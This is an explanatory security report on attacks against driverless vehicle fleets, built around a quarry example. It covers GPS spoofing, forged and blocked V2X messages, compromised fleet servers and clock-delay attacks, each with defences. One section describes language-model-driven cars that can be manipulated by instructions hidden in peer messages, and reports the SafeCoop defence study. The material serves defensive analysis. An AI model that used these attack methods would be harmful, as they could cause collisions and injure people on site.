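The clearest link between interference and deaths is a crash in New Mexico. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountainside before dawn while trying to land at Ruidoso, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. Federal investigators said that US military jamming throughout the area made the plane's GPS malfunction, according to *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026). Pilots had received a warning to expect interference.

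The jamming is established, but how much it contributed to the crash is not. AVweb's *NTSB*, a news report on the investigators' preliminary findings, also mentions that the airport's weather equipment was out of service, which ruled out an instrument approach, and that the crew eventually asked to land by sight. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin, says only that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation.

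The Army may have put jammers there to protect civilian aircraft. According to Humphreys in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), some tests in the region involve spoofing, and the Army placed strong jammers along the edge of the White Sands range so that passing aircraft would lose GPS instead of following a false position. This choice makes sense if losing a position is safer than having a wrong one, which depends on the aircraft having another good way to navigate.

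The grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia is the best-known case of suspected spoofing. The 304-metre ship ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025, on its way from Sudan, and stayed there for more than five weeks. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that a captain at the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that false signals had given the crew a wrong position. Windward, another maritime data company, had already reached a similar view. The article uses the word jamming, but the captain describes spoofing.

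There is strong evidence that someone was transmitting false signals in the area. By the day before the grounding, ships in the Red Sea had reported hours of interference. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships had shown the same straight false tracks in January 2025, at a latitude that matched to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. How the crew used the false position remains uncertain, because AIS data shows what the ship broadcast but not which instruments the officers were watching or whether they doubted them. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the owner had not publicly confirmed the cause, and the shipping association BIMCO writes that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. Spoofing is the most likely explanation for the wrong position, but there is no sign that anyone meant to ground this ship.

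The evidence is weaker for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn, which collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025, while Iran and Israel were exchanging missiles. Lloyd's List reports that interference in the region had affected Front Eagle's AIS. But the Emirates' energy ministry blamed a misjudgement on one of the ships, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025), and Front Eagle's owner also called it a navigational incident. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* argues that bad GPS data "undoubtedly" added to the crews' workload. That is plausible, but the presence of interference in the same waters doesn't show that it contributed to the collision.

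A false position can come from faulty equipment rather than an attack. In May 2022, a bulk carrier came within 200 metres of grounding on the Great Barrier Reef after one of its three GPS units began giving false positions. Australian investigators suspected a faulty antenna, according to MarineLink's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024).

All these ships and aircraft had crews, so the accidents are only indirect evidence about driverless fleets. The drone at White Sands is more like the quarry's carriers, because its software acted on the false position within moments and no crew on board could question it. A carrier's lidar might still detect an obstacle in time, but it might not show that the carrier was on the wrong track. The carrier would also report its false position to the traffic-management software.

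### Defences inside one machine

A second receiver, the usual protection against faults, does little against spoofing because the same false signals reach both receivers. Many receivers also check whether their measured distances to the satellites agree with one another. This can expose one bad satellite, but not spoofing that makes every distance fit the same false position.

Europe's Galileo satellite system has a service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), which adds cryptographic proof that the data its satellites send is genuine. A forger without the secret keys cannot create new data that passes the check. But the proof does not cover the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. A genuine message rebroadcast with a delay can still pass, so receivers need further checks against replay. Authentication also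 does not prevent jamming.

OSNMA is in operation, but the vast majority of autonomous vehicles in use have older hardware that cannot process it, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. They do not give a percentage. A quarry can use OSNMA only if the carriers' receivers support it or the owner can replace those that do not.

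Some antennas can sense the direction a signal comes from, which is harder to fake. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while those from a single spoofer all come from one place. IEEE Spectrum reports that in June 2014 a detector based on this principle alerted the crew of the White Rose of Drachs to a live attack by Humphreys's group. An attacker with several transmitters in different places would be harder to detect this way. The method also needs special antenna hardware, which Aldeen and colleagues note is not always available on autonomous vehicles. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that size and cost matter less on a ship than on a small drone, and the same should be true of a quarry carrier.

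Power monitoring is cheaper. Receivers normally adjust their amplification to the strength of the incoming signal, so a sudden drop in amplification can reveal interference. Android phones already let software read the amplification level, though Argo and colleagues warn that its meaning varies between devices. Power monitoring works well against jamming and crude spoofing but can miss counterfeits that are only slightly stronger than the real signals. It still makes spoofing harder, because an attacker who has to keep the power low cannot drown out the real signals completely, and the receiver can look for traces of them. However, reflected signals leave similar traces, which causes false alarms in cities and would probably do so beside a quarry's rock walls.

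The remaining defence is to compare the satellite position with the machine's own measurements of its motion. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any radio signal, so they can expose a sudden false jump. But their errors accumulate, and navigation software normally uses satellite positions to correct them. If the false position drifts slowly enough, the software may attribute the mismatch to inertial sensor error and adjust the accurate inertial data to fit the false position. The captured drone also had inertial sensors. Autonomous vehicles commonly combine several sensors in this way, but Aldeen and colleagues describe an attack called FusionRipper that deceived production driving software without triggering its internal checks.

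Aldeen and colleagues propose adding a camera and using an AI model to compare the manoeuvre recorded by the camera and motion sensors, such as a right turn, with the one implied by the satellite positions. In their road data, the system caught every false turn, every false movement of a stationary car, and 88% to 93% of cases in which the reported position froze while the car kept moving. They created these attacks by altering recorded data, not by broadcasting false signals, and excluded attacks in which the reported position drifts slowly without changing the apparent manoeuvre.

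Slow drift is therefore the hardest case for a machine checking its own position. A carrier has an advantage over the yacht because its wheels turn on solid ground and no current can push it sideways, but it has far less room for error. Aldeen and colleagues cite a monitor that adds up small discrepancies and can detect deviations of centimetres in less than 60 seconds. If a carrier had two metres to spare, a false drift of five centimetres per second would use that up in 40 seconds, so this monitor could detect it too late.

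## What can an attacker do through the links between machines and to their control centre?

A carrier that cannot detect a slow drift in its satellite-derived position by itself might detect it by comparing that position with reports from the other machines or the fleet server. But those reports also arrive by radio, so an attacker may be able to falsify or block them. What an attacker can do depends mostly on whether they have valid keys, the secret numbers that machines use to prove their identity.

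An outsider has no valid keys. Examples are someone with a radio transmitter outside the quarry fence and a stranger on the internet trying to get into the fleet server. An insider controls a machine or an account that the system trusts, and need not be an employee. A thief who installs software on a parked carrier becomes an insider, because the other machines accept what that carrier sends. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) describes how an outsider can become an insider on the road by stealing a vehicle's digital credentials or by taking over a roadside unit, a fixed radio station that exchanges messages with passing vehicles.

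### What a signature proves

On some links, an outsider can send commands without a cryptographic key. On long American freight trains, a device on the last car reports to the locomotive by radio and can receive commands to apply the brakes at the rear, as SecurityWeek explains. An attacker could send this device forged brake commands, which might stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail, according to *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency CISA first published in July 2025. The devices check messages only with a checksum, a number calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect accidental garbling. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a forged message. CISA knew of no attack that had used this weakness, and an attacker could not exploit it over the internet.

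A digital signature gives much stronger protection. The sender calculates it from the message and a private key that nobody else has, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the message, the check fails. The receiver also has to know whose public key it is using, so the sender supplies a certificate from a trusted authority confirming that the key belongs to an approved vehicle.

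*Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026) lists four properties of a signed V2X message. The receiver can tell that the sender is genuine, that the sender is authorised to send messages of that type, and that nobody has changed the message. The sender also cannot plausibly deny having sent it.

Cryptographic checks do not verify that a message's content is true. As *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains, a vehicle with valid credentials can broadcast a false position that passes every check if an attacker has taken it over or tampered with its sensors. An outsider who spoofs a carrier's satellite receiver can also exploit this without a key for the machine-to-machine link, because the carrier signs the wrong position itself.

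Authentication also fails if the keys don't stay secret. Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, built fixed encryption keys into the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up its robots. A researcher published the keys in July 2025, and anyone nearby could then use them to pass as an authenticated user, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. In a V2X system, the most valuable key belongs to the root certificate authority, which vouches for all the others. An attacker who obtained it would in effect control the entire credential system, according to *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026).

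### Attacks by their effect

Signatures stop an outsider from forging messages, but they protect much less against an insider and not at all against someone who blocks the radio signal.

| Attack | Effect on the receiver | Do signatures stop an outsider? | Do they stop an insider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position or speed | A real machine seems to be elsewhere or to move differently | Yes | No |
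| Invented machine | Something that does not exist seems to be in the way | Yes | No |
| Many false identities | One attacker looks like a crowd | Yes | Partly, if each machine has few certificates |
| Replay | An old message arrives again as if new | Yes, if the receiver also checks its age | No, an insider can sign old content afresh |
| Flooding | Genuine messages arrive late or get lost | No | No |
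| Suppression | An expected message never arrives | No | No |

A false position is most dangerous when another machine relies on it to judge whether a space is free. If an insider makes a carrier report that it has left a narrow stretch of track while it is still there, traffic management may send in the next carrier. An invented machine makes a free space look occupied, so real machines brake or wait unnecessarily. In the quarry, a phantom carrier at the loading point would keep the others in the queue. False event warnings work in a similar way. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) gives the example of a message reporting a road incident that hasn't happened.

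In a Sybil attack, an attacker uses many false identities to make a false report look well supported. A receiver might doubt one vehicle that reports a traffic jam but believe six. Certificates would limit this if each vehicle had only one, but each V2X vehicle holds a pool of certificates that are all valid at the same time and changes between them regularly to avoid being tracked. An attacker who extracted the whole pool from one car might be able to pose as several. The quarry is better protected because the number of carriers (eight) is stored on the server, so a ninth would stand out.

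In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine signed message and sends it again later. The signature is still valid, so the receiver has to use the time stamp or an expired certificate to tell that the message is old. This check works only if the receiver's clock is right.

Flooding a receiver with false messages works even if it rejects them all, because it has to check each signature first. The flood uses up computing time and radio capacity that genuine messages need. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) warns that an attacker may delay the checking of awareness messages and blind or deceive a car's lidar and cameras at the same time. The car would then lose its main means of checking the messages and its sensor readings against each other.

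Longer signatures may make this worse. A powerful enough quantum computer could break current signatures, so engineers are testing replacements. One replacement is 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for the current type, according to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*.

An outsider can suppress messages by jamming the data radio or by forcing machines off a Wi-Fi network. Gaber, El Jazouli and colleagues, in *Autonomous haulage systems in the mining industry*, name forced disconnection as a threat to driverless mining trucks. An insider can be more selective, using what *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* calls a grey hole attack, in which a machine that relays messages for others behaves honestly until they trust it and then drops some of the messages.

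### A convoy with 15 metres to spare

When vehicles drive close together, losing a single message can be enough to cause a crash. Suppose two trucks travel in a convoy at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a time gap of 0.6 seconds. The distance between them is

25 m/s × 0.6 s = 15 m

If both vehicles brake equally hard, they need the same braking distance, so the gap shrinks by the distance the follower travels before it starts braking. If the follower starts 0.6 seconds after the leader, it closes the whole 15-metre gap and stops just as it reaches the truck in front. A radio warning that takes effect after 0.1 seconds would leave 12.5 metres. If an attacker blocks the warning, the follower has to detect the braking with its own sensors, and whether it stops in time depends on how quickly those sensors and its software react.

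Assuming equal braking understates the danger. If the leader slows by 6 m/s every second and a heavily laden follower manages only 5, the leader stops in about 52 metres and the follower in 62.5. That difference uses more than 10 of the 15 metres between them, so the follower must start braking within 0.2 seconds to avoid a crash. An insider in the lead truck could cause the same crash by reporting a steady speed while braking. A false report of hard braking is less dangerous to the convoy, but a car behind it might run into the last truck.

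*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA to simulate the loss of a warning. A lead car braked hard while out of radio range of the third car, and the second car blocked the third's view. When the second car relayed the warning, the third braked 1.49 seconds after the leader and none of the ten runs ended in a collision. Without the relay, the third car braked only when it could see the danger, after 3.52 seconds, and seven of ten runs ended in a rear-end collision. When the second car had no V2X equipment, nine of ten did.

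Nobody attacked the cars in these runs, but the third car would have faced the same danger if the second had deliberately dropped the warning. The driving software was simplified, and the team arranged the scene so that the outcome depended entirely on the relay. The result shows how much one message can matter, but not how often a lost message would cause a crash on a real road.

The same team also tested 50 scenarios with communication faults. At first, only 7 led to a safety failure that correct information would have prevented. Most missing or late messages did no harm because the software could detect or tolerate them, while wrong messages that looked fresh were more likely to change how the car drove. This is consistent with the relay test. Position reports arrive many times a second, so a receiver can easily detect that they have stopped, but brake warnings don't arrive regularly,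 so it can't tell when one is missing.

Wu and colleagues then searched for worse timings and conditions and rewrote some of the scenarios, which raised the number of failures from 7 to 32. Much of the search used a simpler simulator, but an attacker can search for the worst moment in the same way.

### Falsified shared perception

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, tested an insider attack on cars that share what their sensors detect. Each car combined processed lidar data from the others with its own. The attacker's car had a valid identity, so authentication did not stop the attack. It sent slightly altered data that made a real vehicle near the victim appear up to half a metre from its true position.

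Earlier attacks inserted a fake vehicle or erased a real one, and defences look for the large contradictions this causes between cars. Shifting a vehicle's apparent position by half a metre doesn't trigger these defences, since the false outline still mostly overlaps the true one. But the victim's software tracks each vehicle over time and predicts where it is heading. A few small shifts in the same direction look like the start of a lane change, so the victim brakes. Shifts the other way can make a vehicle partly blocking the lane appear to be outside it.

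The team ran the attack in CARLA with two cars, the victim and the attacker. The victim braked without reason on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, and on average the attack cut its speed by about half within a second. In a second test, a stopped vehicle stood partly in the lane. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs, with less than 1.5 seconds left before impact instead of 2.6. In the worst run, it had 0.1 seconds left, too late to stop.

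The team's defence, PoseGuard, detected the attack in all 22 runs. It focuses on the few vehicles that could affect the car's next decision. If the combined data shows one of them in a different place than the car's own sensors show, PoseGuard compares what each car has sent about that place.

The perfect score comes from a small number of simulated runs. In larger tests on recorded driving, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of such attacks in simulated traffic but only about half in data from real vehicles. Existing defences detected at most about 13%. The team set the alarm so that 5% of harmless cases also triggered it. That rate would produce far too many false alarms if a car checked several vehicles ten times a second, although PoseGuard's earlier steps should filter out many of them.

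The attacker in these tests had a copy of the victim's perception software, and all the software came from academic projects. Commercial systems may have defences that their makers have not disclosed. However, the tests used a difficult form of the attack. The V2X perception messages described earlier contain a finished list of objects, and Zhang and colleagues consider shared data of that type trivial to falsify.

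### Vehicles that coordinate in natural language

In some research, vehicles coordinate in ordinary language. One car can tell another that a pedestrian ahead is about to cross but may hesitate, which is hard to express in coordinates. An AI language model in the receiving car uses the message to decide how to drive. This creates a new weakness, because a message can contain instructions that the model may follow, as well as false reports.

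In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated four such cars in 32 critical situations in CARLA. They measured a driving score, which is higher when cars complete their routes safely. They also tested a defence in which further language models compare the messages with one another, with earlier messages and with the receiving car's own observations.

| Condition | Driving score without defence | Driving score with defence |
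|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without attack | 55.94 | not applicable |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | not applicable |
| Messages blocked | 39.60 | not tested |
| Messages delayed or replayed | 42.30 | 46.26 |
| False content | 30.31 | 51.27 |
| False content from many identities | 35.13 | 52.62 |

False content on its own produced the lowest score and was the only attack that left the cars worse off than if they had not cooperated. It cut the share of the route that the cars completed from 72% to 43% but hardly increased collisions with other vehicles. When the attack blocked messages, the cars completed more of their routes than under false content but had nearly three times as many vehicle collisions as in undisturbed cooperation. A site operator concerned mainly about injuries might therefore fear blocked messages more.

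The defence restored most of the score lost to false content but did little against delayed and replayed messages, which were true when the sender wrote them. Its score for detecting attackers, which is lowered by both missed attackers and false accusations, was 62% for false content and 33% for delayed and replayed messages.

The defence was also slow. A check with the main model took about a second, while Gao and colleagues put the requirement for real-time driving at 20 to 500 milliseconds. The delay did not worsen the results because the simulator paused until every model had responded. A real car at 25 m/s would cover about 25 metres during a one-second check. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

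### Attacks through the control centre

An attacker who controls the fleet server can give the carriers orders directly, whereas one who controls a single carrier has to deceive the others. Signatures do not prevent this, because the server signs false missions with its genuine key. The attacker could give the whole fleet missions like the one that led to the head-on collision in the SUCCESS team's simulation.

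An attacker could use remote driving to steer a single carrier directly, or could leave the operator in control and falsify what the operator sees, for example by showing old video of an empty track. Altering the map is less direct, but the effect can last longer. If the attacker moves the edge of a permitted zone, the carriers may keep using the altered map after the site has shut the attacker out.

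Machines that need to know their position to within centimetres usually rely on corrections from a reference station. The station stands at a known point, so it can measure the current error in the satellite signals and send the machines a correction. If an attacker adds two metres to the correction, every machine that uses it miscalculates its position by two metres in the same direction. The reported distances between the machines stay correct, so the traffic-management software detects no conflict, even though the whole fleet is driving closer to the edge of the track or to people on foot.

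An attacker can forge a remote stop command or block a real one. A forged stop may leave a carrier standing in the way of a human-driven machine, but blocking a real stop is usually more dangerous. A carrier that halts whenever it stops receiving messages is protected against jamming, but a compromised server can withhold only the stop command and keep sending the routine messages that show the link is working. This is a good reason to have a separate emergency-stop network, provided it does not depend on the same server.

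An attacker who compromises the control server can reach every carrier, because the server is connected to all of them, has authority to command them and, on many systems, also distributes their software. Adding carriers does not make the attack harder, since the attacker still has to break into only one server. Mining companies increasingly want central coordination. Cooper, writing about autonomous mining trucks in 2026, describes a system from the supplier CiDi that combines driverless haulage, dispatch and remotely driven excavation across a whole mine. If a supplier runs the server for several customers, a break-in could affect all their sites.

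### Known weaknesses and incidents

Security researchers have found such weaknesses in real fleets. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, August 2025) reported critical flaws that exposed all of Pudu Robotics' service robots, which include restaurant, cleaning and delivery robots. By this account, the company ignored emails about the flaws until the researcher contacted its biggest customers. Fortune (2026) reported that one person had gained access to thousands of DJI robot vacuum cleaners, which depend on remote cloud servers. A fleet of haulers, which could do more harm than robot vacuums, may depend on a server in the same way.

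Researchers found flaws in an FJ Dynamics kit that steers tractors automatically. *Talks & Presentations*, the web page of one of the researchers, f0rw4rd, lists press coverage that put the number of affected tractors at more than 46,000 and described remote tracking and control. FJ Dynamics published an account of flaws and fixes. One flaw could have let an attacker within Bluetooth range take over the device and possibly manipulate the steering.

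*Hijacking a Fleet of Agricultural Vehicles*, a case study by the security firm ivision, examines a device that delivers files to the onboard computers of large farm vehicles. Customers of the unnamed supplier had a limited administrator account. A flaw allowed an attacker to turn these limited rights into full ones and upload malware that could spread to every deployed device.

Similar flaws affect cars. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes weaknesses, since patched, that let hackers unlock the doors and start the engine of every connected vehicle from two large carmakers. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg warn that the security gaps have moved from the car's computers to the apps and cloud services it uses (Göteborgs universitet, *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*). McRae (2026), in *Your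 car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reports that more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from such outside services. Many of those vulnerabilities may give an attacker no control over how a car moves.

An attack on a fleet may not need a server. Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024) showed that an attacker could wirelessly control electronic logging devices, which US law requires in modern commercial trucks, and use them to send commands to a truck's internal network. McGuirk reports in *Keeping industrial vehicles secure in a digital landscape* that the researchers slowed a moving truck in a test. Their malicious software that could spread from truck to truck was only a design.

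The incident on record in mining is a ransomware attack on a service provider. S&P Global's *Cybersecurity key concern for Australian iron ore, coal amid potential supply risks* (2025) describes it as a threat to supply that could lead to penalties for late shipments, and does not link it to any accident.

There is no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which someone deliberately caused an accident through the links of a fleet of robots or driverless mining, farming or road vehicles. Researchers searched for and reported most of the known flaws. The public record may be incomplete, because a carrier carrying out a false mission looks much like one with a software fault unless the site keeps a trustworthy log of who sent the order.

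## How can delayed messages or wrong clocks cause harm?

A log of who sent which command is reliable only if the clocks that timestamp its entries are accurate. An attacker can make those clocks inaccurate by delaying some messages for a fraction of a second, without forging or altering any.

Carriers usually need far more accurate clocks to keep to time slots than to judge whether a position report is fresh. Suppose the eight carriers take turns transmitting in 10-millisecond slots. A carrier whose clock is wrong by 10 milliseconds transmits entirely in another carrier's slot, but a carrier moving at 10 metres per second travels only 10 centimetres in that time.

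### Setting a clock by exchanging messages

Machines on a network usually correct their clocks by exchanging messages, as in the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), common in industry, and the Network Time Protocol (NTP), common on the internet. In the quarry, the server could send a message at time t1 by its own clock, and the carrier would receive it at t2 by the carrier's clock. The carrier would reply at t3, and the server would receive the reply at t4 and send that time to the carrier.

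Call the amount by which the carrier's clock is ahead the offset. If the first message takes a time a to arrive and the reply takes a time b, then

t2 − t1 = a + offset

t4 − t3 = b − offset

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives

((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)) / 2 = offset + (a − b) / 2

The carrier knows the four times but neither a nor b. It therefore assumes that both messages took equally long, which removes the last term:

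offset = ((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)) / 2

*Encryption is Futile* (Annessi, Fabini and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in arbitrary time units. One clock is 10 units ahead and each message takes 2 units, so the two differences are 12 and −8, and the formula correctly gives 10. If an attacker delays the reply so that it takes 8 units, the second difference becomes −2 and the formula gives 7. The machine then sets its clock back by only 7 units, leaving it 3 units ahead.

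An extra delay D in one direction shifts the estimate by D/2. Delaying the reply leaves the carrier's clock ahead, and delaying the server's message leaves it behind.

Repeating the exchange doesn't solve the problem, because each exchange gives two equations for three unknowns (the offset and the two travel times). The carrier could measure the travel times separately only if its clock already agreed with the server's. Annessi and colleagues conclude that no protocol can rule out this attack entirely, although a machine can limit the error.

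### Why encryption does not help

Encryption and signatures protect a message's content, but a delay doesn't change the content. The time stamp still correctly shows when the message was sent, and nothing in the message records how long it took to arrive.

Annessi and colleagues identified encrypted PTP messages by their length, timing and direction, and delayed only those. An attacker who delays all traffic in one direction doesn't need to identify the PTP messages. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Barreto and colleagues showed that a device inserted into the line can shift a clock synchronised by any protocol of this type, and that the protocol cannot detect the shift.

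*Time Protocol Security Requirements* (Mizrahi, 2014) lists the attacks on time protocols and the access each one needs. An outsider without keys can impose a false time only by delaying messages or by spoofing the master clock's time source. Delaying messages requires a position on their route, such as control of a switch between the fleet server and the radio mast. That is harder to get than a place outside the fence from which to jam.

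An insider can more easily use malicious software on a carrier to skew its clock little by little while its messages look normal. *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) finds this difficult to detect from the network.

### A two-metre error

Suppose an attacker delays a carrier's replies by 400 milliseconds. The carrier's clock ends up 200 milliseconds ahead, so the carrier stamps every position report with a time that is 200 milliseconds too late. If traffic management uses the last report and the carrier's speed to work out where the carrier is now, a carrier moving at 10 metres per second appears

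10 m/s × 0.2 s = 2 m

behind its true position. A machine crossing in front of it then has 2 metres less room than the software calculates. If the attacker delays the server's messages instead, the carrier appears 2 metres too far forward, and the machine following it loses the room. At the loading zone's limit of 20 km/h, the error would be about 1.1 metres.

### Stale reports and lost alarms

Lisova and colleagues describe two ways in which a wrong clock endangers the quarry. In one, a control unit accepts old data as fresh and makes a wrong decision. Suppose the server rejects position reports that are more than 500 milliseconds old. If its clock is 200 milliseconds behind the carrier's, it accepts reports up to 700 milliseconds old, and a carrier moving at 10 metres per second could be 7 metres from its reported position instead of 5. A larger error would let an attacker replay recorded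 messages. If the server's clock is ahead of the carrier's, the server rejects good reports, which would probably just halt production. A carrier whose clock is ahead of the server's could reject a genuine stop command as out of date, which is more dangerous.

A wrong clock can also make transmissions collide. With eight slots of 10 milliseconds, a full cycle lasts 80 milliseconds. A clock error of 200 milliseconds equals two full cycles plus 40 milliseconds, so the carrier transmits four slots away from its own. In every cycle, its messages and those of the carrier assigned to that slot block each other. If either carrier sends an alarm because a person has stepped onto the track, nobody receives it.

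Lisova and colleagues inferred both failures from the design of the network and did not test them. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2019), in *Time Synchronization Attack and Countermeasure for Multi-System Scheduling in Remote Estimation*, support the second failure with a proof and a simulation. In their model, several sensors report to one station over a shared channel, and two messages sent at the same time are both lost. They proved that if the sensors follow the most efficient schedule, an attacker who shifts clocks with forged GPS signals can make any sensor that uses no more than half the slots lose all its messages. In their simulation with three sensors, the attacker needed to shift only one sensor's clock. That sensor then transmitted in another's slot, and neither could get a message through.

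Guo and colleagues also designed schedules that work despite any constant shift of the clocks. Each sensor transmits in a pattern of slots chosen so that at least one of its messages per cycle avoids collision. But the schedule's length rises steeply with the number of machines. For eight carriers, the shortest such schedule has 2⁸ = 256 slots and guarantees each carrier one message per cycle. With 10-millisecond slots, that is one guaranteed message every 2.56 seconds instead of every 80 milliseconds, which is too slow for a carrier that must stop after half a second without contact.

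On direct 5G links between vehicles or drones, some devices serve as a timing reference for others. An attacker who impersonates one of them could put nearby devices out of sync and delay safety-critical messages, according to *Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications* (2025).

Wrong clocks can also do harm inside a single machine, because a carrier has to match each lidar scan with a camera image from the same moment. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on clocks (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), describes how malicious software in a self-driving car could give each sensor a different time. The attacker would need deep access to the car's software but no knowledge of its AI. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites experiments by Finkenzeller and colleagues in which such mismatches worsened object detection, with late lidar data doing much more damage than late camera images.

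### When the time comes from satellites

Many sites and networks set their master clock by GNSS, so someone who falsifies satellite signals can disrupt the schedule without changing the calculated position. If the attacker delayed all the signals equally, a carrier could transmit in the wrong time slot while the map still showed it in the right place.

*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) proves that no one-way time signal can be fully secured against delay, even if it is authenticated. A satellite receiver sends no reply, so it cannot measure the round-trip time and therefore cannot tell a late signal from an error in its own clock.

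Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, depends on the receiver having roughly the right time. The satellites send each proof of authenticity before they publish the key needed to check it. A receiver whose clock is far enough behind may therefore accept data forged with an already published key. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) covers attacks that manipulate the receiver's time.

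The harm from a false satellite time in the quarry depends on which clocks it reaches. If the server passes it on to every carrier, all the clocks shift together and the carriers stay in their slots. The danger is greater if each carrier sets its clock by its own receiver and the false signal covers only one end of the quarry. A shift of days could cause trouble even if all the clocks shared it, because a machine needs the date to tell whether a digital certificate has expired (IETF Journal, *A New Security Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*).

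Mobile networks also need precise time. In many of them, base stations and devices take turns on the same frequency, so neighbouring stations have to switch between sending and receiving at the same time. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) warns that a spoofed master clock passes false time to all the radio units below it, and that a gradual drift can go undetected by simple alarm limits. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports that attacks on the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) made a base station fail. A quarry with its own 5G network could therefore lose its server link without anyone jamming the data radio.

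The evidence for vehicles is less direct. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) sent forged GPS signals to a commercial V2X unit, which then broadcast false positions and speeds of up to 200 km/h. Some reported accelerations were close to 20 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage, but the system raised no alarm. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that an attacker can also manipulate satellite-based synchronisation, but they did not measure clock errors or lost messages.

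### Protecting the clocks

The cheapest defence against delay is to limit the round trip. The carrier can measure how long an exchange takes in total, even though it can't divide that time between the two directions, and it can discard any exchange that takes too long. Annessi and colleagues show that the remaining error is at most

(longest accepted round trip − shortest possible travel times) / 2 + drift since the last accepted exchange

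Suppose the carrier accepts round trips of up to 60 milliseconds and each message needs at least 10. An attacker can then shift the clock by no more than

(60 − 10 − 10) / 2 = 20 ms

plus drift, which misplaces a carrier at 10 metres per second by about 20 centimetres. The 400-millisecond delay would fail this check at once. It could succeed only if the carrier had no limit, or if the link was normally so slow and irregular that the limit had to be generous, as it might be over a satellite. A fixed limit also stops an attacker who raises the delay in small steps, which a check for sudden jumps would miss.

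Annessi and colleagues are pessimistic because they consider systems whose clocks must agree to within 10 microseconds, and a limit on round-trip time can't guarantee that on an untrusted network. Judging the age of a quarry carrier's position report takes much less precision. But the same limit would not protect the schedule in the example, because 20 milliseconds is two whole slots.

Narula and Humphreys set out three conditions for a secure two-way exchange. Both sides must send signals an attacker cannot predict, the attacker must have no appreciably faster route, and the normal round-trip time must be known to within the error the system can tolerate. Distance is a minor problem in a quarry because a radio signal covers a kilometre in about 3 microseconds. The time messages spend waiting in radios and switches varies much more.

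Secure time protocols meet only part of these needs. Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to NTP, so an outsider can't pose as the time server, but it can't prove that a message arrived promptly. Support for NTS is also incomplete. *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) recommends it for a system that issues digital certificates, but the time software in the paper's prototype did not support it. In a PTP experiment cited in *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks*, authentication in software added at least 70 microseconds of delay. A carrier moves less than a millimetre in that time, but the clocks in mobile base stations must agree to within about 1 microsecond.

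Comparing several time sources can expose a false one. The certificate system just mentioned checks the time on three servers and changes its clock only if most of them agree. If they don't, it waits for an administrator, which is acceptable for issuing certificates but not for a moving carrier. The sources also have to be independent, because three servers behind the same delayed radio link would all give the same wrong time, and so might three that set their clocks by GPS. A quarry would do better to compare GPS time with an accurate clock of its own.

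A second route to the same server can also help. *PTPsec* (2024) compares travel times around a loop of network paths, and in its tests it detected constant and slowly growing delays with microsecond accuracy. It needs at least one additional path on which messages take equally long in both directions. An operator can build such a path between fixed equipment, but a carrier that reaches the site through a single radio has no second path.

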